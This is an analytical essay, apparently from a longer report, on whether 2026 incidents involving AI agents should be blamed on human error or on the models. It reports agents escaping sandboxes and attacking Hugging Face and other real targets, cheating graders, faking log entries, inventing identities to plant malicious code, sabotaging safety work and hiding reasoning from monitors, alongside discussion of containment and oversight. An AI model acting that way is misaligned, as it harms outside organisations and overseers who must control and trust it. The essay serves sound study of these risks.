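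Human error played a larger part in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's because of misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls meant to keep them off the internet. If a test's designers leave that connection open by mistake, a model can do damage without defeating any controls. It might be following its instructions, if it has been told to attack a practice target and cannot tell that the target is real. The configuration error would then explain nearly all of the damage. If the model had clear evidence that it was attacking a real organisation and carried on, its conduct would be a second necessary cause, as it was at Hugging Face.

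The same question applies to the incidents involving Meta's and Google's models, which occurred in tests run with the security firm Irregular. An outside tester adds another organisation whose procedures may have failed, and each party may assume that the other has checked the sandbox. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta as smaller than OpenAI's.

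Either human or AI failure could explain why several companies had similar trouble within a few months. They may all have tested models carelessly under the same pressure to release quickly, or they may all have trained models with the same tendency to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. One disclosure also leads to others, because a company that reads about a competitor's incident is likely to search its own records. The cluster of reports in July and August is therefore weak evidence of when such incidents began.

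### The dispute over "rogue" AI

The AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, the cybersecurity researcher Oli Buckley and the economist Christian Catalini are among those who object to calling these agents rogue. Critics of the term have argued, in an essay by Robert Hart in The Verge and elsewhere, that it excuses the company. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, and the technology journalist Casey Newton have answered that denying the models' part is misleading.

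Critics can cite much of OpenAI's own report. The company chose a test of hacking, removed the filters, gave the agents days to work and set some of them impossible tasks. It had trained the research model to persist and had unintentionally rewarded it for breaking into places where it did not belong. Staff saw the results in May and June. Saying "the agents escaped" leaves all of this out. Talk of rogue AI may also serve the company's interests, since a model that outwits its makers sounds impressive to customers and investors. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI called its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" and described the incident as a warning to the world, which makes the company's own lapse sound like a problem everyone shares.

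Many security specialists would add that the remedies are familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises readers to isolate whatever runs code and monitor credentials closely, and notes that these lessons predate the news. It considers the operator's speed and autonomy new, but finds little new in the techniques.

The reply to the critics is that their description leaves out what the agents did. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. Hundreds of them organised themselves, divided the work and continued after noting that it was out of scope, which a reader would not guess from being told only that a company had failed to secure a test. An account that omits this is not neutral. It also implies that a better sandbox would have solved the whole problem, when the model would still have had a tendency to break rules. *The Hugging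 Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence and written in a personal capacity by one of the METR and Redwood investigators, called the incident a major warning shot.

Part of this dispute is about facts, some of which are still uncertain. Accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face, which reached a similar conclusion in its later reconstruction, called the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The researchers warn that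 the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that an AI model did the sorting.

The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though all of these were small experiments. The two statements may refer to different records. If the outside researchers are right, investigators of later incidents cannot assume that an agent's transcript is accurate when they try to decide what the agent did and what people did.

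Accounts differ on how many models were involved. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that there were three, one of which had not gone through the usual training. OpenAI names two in the attack on Hugging Face and another in the events of July 19, which could account for the difference. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and a statement about which outside parties were involved.

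The independent evidence is biased towards explaining the break-ins as AI failures, because OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it mainly to what the agents did, wrote and said to each other. The investigators agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training before publication. As a result, there is a detailed independent account of the models' conduct but almost none of the company's.

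The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and Wijk told The Indian Express that it was "very credulous". Its summaries may therefore make the agents look more capable, organised or well-meaning than they were.

The dispute is also partly about what "rogue" means. It can mean that the agents acted outside what anybody had authorised, which is accurate. It can also mean that they defied their training, which is at best half true, since OpenAI had trained them on tasks that sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Or it can suggest hostility towards people, for which the investigators found no evidence. The agents mostly tried to deceive a scoring program, and their reasoning about how to avoid human detection was rare and weak. A critic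 who denies that the agents were hostile and a commentator who says they acted without authorisation therefore agree about what happened.

Other terms have the same problem. Willison calls the attack accidental, which is right from OpenAI's point of view because nobody there intended it. From Hugging Face's point of view, hundreds of agents spent a weekend deliberately trying to get into its systems. "Cheating" suggests that the agents knew the rules, and "malfunction" suggests that they failed to do what they were built for, whereas they competently did what some of their training had encouraged. "Misaligned" is the most precise available term, as long as readers remember that it describes how a model's behaviour relates to what people wanted and doesn't specify who made it that way.

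The two camps also disagree about blame, but less than it seems. Saying that an agent caused something does not mean it should be punished. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and was in the best position to prevent the harm, but one can accept all of that and still think the models' behaviour was the most alarming part of the incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, is an example. His organisation expects AI to become far more dangerous, and he complained to The Indian Express that OpenAI could run a swarm of thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing".

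The critics of "rogue" are right that the word can protect a company, whatever its defenders intend. Public attention is limited, and a story about scheming agents leaves less of it for an on-call decision in June. But "human error" can also protect a company, by turning attention to whoever was on call that night and away from the managers who approved the test and the training that shaped the model. It also reassures customers that the product itself is sound, as Amazon's statement did.

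Blame within OpenAI is much harder to assign from outside, because its report doesn't include how common sandbox probing was or what the responders had been told to do about it. Reason's substitution test depends on whether other qualified responders might also have let the June test continue. If agents were probing their sandboxes every week and nobody had ever stopped a test for it, most would have, and the responsibility would lie with those who had allowed that to become normal. If the responders had clear instructions to stop a test when this happened, their decision would look worse.

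## Does blaming human error understate the risk from more capable systems?

The same human mistake can do more damage when a more capable system is there to exploit it, so the danger could be growing even if every AI incident on record required a person's mistake. Critics of the "human error" explanation also argue that a persistent agent can defeat defences designed for chance failures, that some AI failures happen even when nobody skipped a step, and that past incidents are a poor guide to future systems.

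### Fewer mistakes but more harm

A company could estimate its expected harm from exploited mistakes by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm per year = m × q × s

Here m is the number of exploitable mistakes staff make in a year, such as leaving a password in public code, q is the chance that an AI system finds and uses a given mistake, and s is the average harm when it does. Suppose s stays at 1 while staff become more careful and AI systems become more capable.

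| | Mistakes a year (m) | Chance of exploitation (q) | Expected harm | Incidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 100% |
| More capable systems | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 100% |

The staff have halved their mistakes, but expected harm has risen fifteenfold. Every incident in both rows involves human error, since the formula counts only harm that begins with a mistake. To bring expected harm back to 0.2 without changing q, the staff could make only two mistakes every three years.

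These numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that q is rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time.

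Human error contributed here too. AISI had misconfigured the network's router, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer systems. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and made no progress, so the models differed in q, not m. An analyst who attributed all 23 successes to human error would miss this difference.

Zero Energy probably overstates q for a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security team was watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing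 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

The formula also supports a reply to the critics, which is that careful work becomes more valuable as systems become more capable. Preventing one mistake avoids 0.01 units of harm in the first row and 0.3 in the second, or 30 times as much. Haigh drew a similar conclusion. He acknowledged that his advice was not new, but he wanted organisations to follow it much faster and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, compared with a median of 43 days in Verizon's latest data.

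Defenders can also use capable models to find mistakes before attackers do, which would lower m. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how officials gave teams access to advanced models and let them build their own tools for checking government code. The mistakes that remain after a clean-up may also be the hardest to find, so q might rise by less than a test on untidy systems suggests. A high share of incidents caused by human error is therefore no reason for comfort, but preventing errors may still be the right response.

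### Many attempts at a small gap

Suppose that in Reason's Swiss cheese model a hazard has to pass four independent defensive layers, and each lets through one hazard in ten. One hazard in 10,000 then gets through all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which may be safe enough if hazards are rare and arrive at random.

An agent that is looking for a way through can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

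1 − (1 − p)^N

This is because the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10,000, the chance of a breach grows as follows.

| Attempts (N) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At 10,000 attempts, the average number of successes is one. The chance of at least one success is only 63%, because some series of attempts would contain several and others none.

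The agent may not need to get through all four layers in a single attempt. If it can pass one layer, keep its position and start on the next, it needs ten attempts per layer on average, or 40 in total. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly preserved their progress by leaving each other notes and files.

Attempts can also be cheap. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget, so 10,000 such runs would cost about $1.7 million. Most criminals could not afford that, but a government could. One run can include many separate attempts, so each attempt would cost far less than $168.

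The formula can overstate the danger if attempts are not independent. If one system in 10,000 has a particular flaw, an agent that tries to exploit it 10,000 times on a system without the flaw will fail every time. Copies of one model may also try similar methods. If 10,000 copies try only 100 different methods between them, the chance of success is closer to 1% than to 63%. But the formula can also understate the danger, because an agent that learns from its failures will have a better chance on later attempts.

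Detection makes the biggest difference. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would then have only about a 1% chance of breaking in before the alarm, however many attempts it planned. The lack of a security team is therefore very important when interpreting the Zero Energy result. But detection helps only if somebody responds, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert in June.

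Monitoring may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well its models could follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-6 Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control might be able to keep its plans out of the text that monitors read. But when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, a specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught nearly every attempt.

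Security engineers could fairly object that the argument applies to accident prevention, not their own work, since they have always assumed an opponent who searches for gaps. But engineers who say this concede the critics' main point, that companies should treat their own agents as possible opponents. AISI reached this conclusion after its own incident, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

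### When developers made no obvious mistake

If developers follow the best known procedure and a model still behaves badly, nobody has made an error in the ordinary sense. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin.

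The agent received the reward only for reaching the coin, so the researchers had not made a mistake in the reward. But in every training level, an agent that ran to the right would have earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between the two goals. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

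Always putting the coin in the same place could be called the human error here. Langosco and colleagues found that moving it in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But developers can use that remedy only if they already suspect which two goals the agent might confuse. The developers of a large language model cannot list all the possibilities, because the model learns from an enormous range of texts and tasks.

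*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports a less predictable failure. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to this kind of cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected, but at about the same point it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

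This failure did involve a fault in the tasks, which the researchers had chosen for their loopholes. But an engineer who found those loopholes would probably have expected the model to cheat on programming tests, not to sabotage safety research. The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Developers who ignore this finding now might be making an error, but a few years earlier nobody could have blamed them for not knowing it.

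### AISI's agents on the open internet

In July 2026, AISI had an incident while comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Both choices were common practice in such tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are very rough, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

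That agent tried a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

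AISI identified several lapses in this incident, even though it seems like a clear example of a failure without one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests, and detected the problem only when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. It also admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

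The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI (2026), they listed the networks to attack and several off-limits systems but did not cover how the agents could use the open internet. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters had attacked real targets.

AISI had reason to expect trouble, because the attack on Hugging Face was already public when the runs began on July 25, and on July 21 AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. But Willison's reaction does not explain why an agent trying to pass a test would invent people to deceive a stranger. A human tester with the same incomplete instructions would almost certainly not have done so. In some of the runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had all the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

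The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI can cause trouble without a procedural lapse. It is better evidence that a modest lapse can lead to behaviour the model's developers did not foresee. A stricter procedure would have prevented the attack on the open-source project but would not have changed the model's disposition to attempt one.

### Attacks in simulation

AISI then built an evaluation to measure how often models would attempt such attacks. It gave each model a difficult hacking task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network's responses to everything the tested model did, including replies from the software developers it tried to deceive.

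According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a lower figure for GPT-6 Astra from AISI, which counted such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). The test, the scoring or the model version must have differed, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 29.2% figure.

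When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. Those who favour the human-process explanation can reasonably call the original wording a lapse. But a rate of 0.4% is still a problem at scale, because 1,000 runs, if independent, would have about a 98% chance of including at least one attack.

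GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. A person who gave that answer would share responsibility for what followed. Not asking is no safer in itself, but GPT-6 Astra completed more attacks than the older models despite its requests for permission.

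It is unclear how well any of this predicts behaviour outside a simulation. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

But a model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one. In a test run by Irregular, the invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and somebody had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and broke into it. Even a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated would be dangerous if it often made that mistake.

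Simulations can also make models look safer than they are. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 programming tasks, based on its employees' earlier work. An automatic monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, as better aligned. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found little misbehaviour. It did not consider this substantial evidence, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

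The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that these results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which training suppresses known kinds of misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem. That is possible, but the essay also claims that less serious flags were almost equally common in the two models. OpenAI's figures show a fall of nearly a third, from 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks to 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's.

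Both sets of results could be accurate. Most of OpenAI's tasks were ordinary programming, where a model has little reason to attack anyone, while AISI designed its task to provoke an attack. GPT-6 Astra is also much better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that a weaker model would fail to finish, even if the weaker model attempted them just as often. A more capable model could therefore behave better on average and still do more harm when it does misbehave.

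### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to doubts that existing safeguards would be enough for future models, but this was the outlet's interpretation.

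People who see AI safety as a matter of sound process can point out that the release process worked in this case, since staff tested the model, found a fault and did not put it on sale. Their opponents can point out that OpenAI had good reason to be careful after the summer's break-ins and still trained a model that did not reliably stay within its limits. Nobody has publicly identified a mistake that caused this behavior, though there may have been one, and the press reports don't include how often the model exceeded its limits or what it did.

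The decision prevented one release, but OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, around mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company said the public version had stricter protections against dangerous hacking requests than the one AISI had tested.

Developers seldom publicise failures they catch before release, so incident records probably contain mainly cases where the process broke down, and an analyst will find a lapse in nearly all of them. But the bad models that developers caught in time are the best evidence of how often careful training still goes wrong.

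### From past systems to future ones

Almost all of the statistics on human error come from systems that could not plan an attack, and even recent evidence quickly becomes outdated. In December 2025, AISI published a review of two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but no tested model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, an agent in an AISI test invented identities to deceive a stranger.

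Models' abilities had been changing just as fast. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was passing 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in an AISI test suite, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed an earlier, weaker simulated network in two of ten attempts. The models that defeated Zero Energy every time came out within months.

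Incident counts can also hide the risk of rare but very large harms. Suppose an industry has 1,000 ordinary incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $50 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $500 million a year, five times that of the ordinary incidents combined. Yet the industry has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, and someone studying the records of such a decade could wrongly conclude that ordinary mistakes were the whole problem.

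A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 26%, an industry would still have about a 5% chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without a disaster would therefore rule out yearly risks above roughly 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a risk of 10%. Even that limited conclusion assumes that the systems stay the same for all ten years.

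The argument's weakness is that it relies on assumed values for the probability and severity of a disaster that has never happened. Doubling the assumed severity doubles the expected harm without any new evidence. The same reasoning would justify spending heavily to prevent almost any catastrophe a person can describe. To be persuasive, the argument needs independent evidence that the disaster could happen, such as tests of what systems can do and observations of how they behave.

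The evidence shows that serious misbehaviour is possible but not that it is common. After Irregular's misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models to recognise misconduct by others. The result also applies only to the models that existed at the time, which is the limitation critics complain about.

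A sceptic can add that trends are no more certain than old records, since progress may slow or defences may catch up. AISI's forecast about Zero Energy was wrong, and forecasts can be wrong in the other direction too. The best response is to repeat the measurements with each new generation of models. According to Engadget, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

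### What people still decide

The most direct reply to all these arguments is that people still decide whether to train a model, what it can access and when to release it. Oli Buckley, a critic of the word "rogue", attributes the Hugging Face attack to such decisions rather than to any agenda of the models' own. On this view, more capable models make these human decisions more important.

In *Going rogue*, Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but rejects the comfort that people might take from them. He compares the attack to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which designers tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it pursues this goal so effectively that it destroys everything people care about. The AI never invents a goal of its own, and its designers clearly made a mistake in the goal they set, so "human error" would accurately describe the disaster.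 The example shows that a failure can be entirely traceable to people and still be catastrophic, though it does not show that such a disaster is likely.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes a position between the two, arguing that AI companies are responsible for their models' behavior but do not fully control it. This fits the evidence from 2026 better than either view alone. AISI's staff could have decided not to allow internet access, but they allowed it based on a wrong prediction about what the models would do with it.

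People can rely less on such predictions by choosing limits that work whatever the model does. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, whereas before they could allow it by default. But staff learn less from a more restricted test about what a model could do in an attacker's hands. Companies that sell agents face a similar tradeoff, because customers want agents that can use email, databases and the web.

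Another objection is that work on speculative risks takes effort away from known ones. An engineer who spends a month studying how a future model might deceive its makers cannot spend that month separating test databases from live ones. Raji and colleagues made a version of this complaint in 2022. People harmed by faulty products are also easy to identify, unlike the victims of a disaster that may never happen.

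The objection is reasonable even if one accepts all four of the critics' arguments. In the formula m × q × s, halving the number of mistakes reduces expected harm as much as halving the chance that a system exploits each one. If a company knows how to halve its mistakes cheaply and nobody knows how to make models less inclined to exploit them, it should reduce its mistakes first.

That reasoning has limits, because each further reduction in mistakes is usually harder to achieve than the last. In the earlier example, the company would have to prevent nearly 97% of its original mistakes to keep harm from rising, and few organisations could manage that. Reducing mistakes would also not prevent harm that starts some other way.

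Many precautions, such as narrow permissions, isolated test systems and prompt attention to alerts, protect a company from careless employees, criminals and misaligned agents alike. Research into how training shapes a model's goals competes more directly with the prevention of human error for funding. That research would not have stopped Anthropic from publishing its source code or an office worker from emailing the wrong patient's records, and a company that expects models to remain roughly as capable as they are now has less reason to pay for it.

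## What does the choice of framing change in practice?

An investigator who attributes an AI incident to human error usually recommends staff training, a second reviewer, narrower permissions or a staged rollout. One who attributes it to the model is more likely to recommend changing the model's training, testing for misalignment before release, or pausing development.

Amazon blamed user error for the Kiro outage and required peer review. If it had blamed the agent's judgement, the obvious response would have been to test how Kiro handles live systems and retrain it if necessary. Neither kind of remedy is enough alone, because narrower permissions don't change what a model tries to do and retraining a model doesn't restrict an employee with the same access.

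### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose

Three documents from the weeks after the Hugging Face attack show which remedies the companies preferred: OpenAI's technical report (August 26), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28).

Safety cases come from older hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers must make this argument before they proceed, whereas a postmortem explains a failure afterwards. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. It does not cover the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI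 plans to make training AI models safer in three*.

| Remedy | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Block direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work | Keep hacking tests offline by default, and check the sandbox before each one | Have models attack their own sandboxes to find gaps |
| Monitoring | Monitor models' reasoning and actions, and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes | Block attempts to escape, end the task and alert a person | Pause a run automatically after a serious alert, and keep records that agents cannot alter |
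| Training and testing | Train models to avoid unauthorised access, and test unreleased models too | Remove or repair training tasks that reward cheating | Clean up training tasks, and track whether models recognise tests |
| Limits on development | Set thresholds for intervening in a training run | Pause higher-risk training for several weeks | Require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues |

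Neither company treated the two sets as alternatives. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Zvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If OpenAI had seen only a faulty sandbox, it would have had less reason to stop training.

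One of OpenAI's new procedures would probably have changed the June 27 decision by on-call staff to let a test continue after an alert. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will also interrupt some harmless work, and staff who receive many false alarms may become quick to dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false.

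The two sets of remedies are hardest to separate in those training tasks. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, including rewarding a model for cheating. To see what such faults could do, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

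So a reviewer's ordinary mistake can help produce a misaligned model, and better review can help prevent one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the summer's misbehaviour began this way, because the researchers chose only flawed tasks. Anthropic does not believe flawed tasks were the only cause.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points during its incident and given it clearer signs that its target was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

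The new explanation led to new tests, including a hacking task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but a company that stopped at that explanation could have repaired the sandbox and never measured these rates. Better monitoring might not have been enough either. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the target as simulated.

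By November, OpenAI was describing the remedies as layers whose importance changes over a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once employees and customers give the model wider access. This is sensible, but it makes a model's good behaviour matter most outside the laboratory, where developers have the least control over what it encounters. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the evidence in its safety case is good enough, which makes the case less convincing. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee it.

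### How blameless postmortems work

In a blameless postmortem, the people involved in an incident describe what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, on the understanding that their employer will not punish them for honest mistakes. Google and the online marketplace Etsy helped popularize the practice among software companies. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* advises writers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted on the information they had.

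Usually, one engineer assembles a timeline from logs and messages, and the others correct it and add what they were thinking at each point. The group then lists the contributing factors and assigns each repair to a named person. Colleagues review the document before the team shares it more widely. The engineers remain responsible for the repairs, and most versions of the practice do not protect anyone who deliberately caused harm.

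The best evidence for the practice comes from outside software and mainly concerns reporting. Denmark made air traffic controllers' safety reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. The number of reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). Greater danger could hardly explain a 60-fold increase, so controllers must have been reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves. But Denmark had also made it an offence not to report, so protection alone may not explain the rise.

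In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Units where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes had more recorded errors, probably because nurses in the other units hid theirs. Eight units is a small sample, and neither study shows that openness led to fewer accidents. Software teams have adopted the practice mostly because of evidence like this and their own experience.

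The practice suits a team of engineers, who can check the account against the logs and will have to live with the repairs. Neither is true of the public, which depends on the company to choose which incidents to investigate and what to publish. Some readers may also be victims who want compensation. Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded more details from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that Anthropic's earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office questioned whether Anthropic would ever have found the incidents by itself.

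A company can answer such questions without naming or punishing an employee. Protecting staff from blame doesn't require protecting the company, although a company could easily use the language of blamelessness to do both. The harder objection is that companies respond to punishment much as controllers do. If each disclosure brings a subpoena, a company has a reason not to search its records too carefully. Denmark's rule suggests a compromise in which regulators treat a company more leniently if it reports an incident promptly and more severely if it conceals one.

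### The Medicare disclosure

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10 by writing to a publicly available email address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records or other sensitive data.

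Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written to the agency that runs Medicare.

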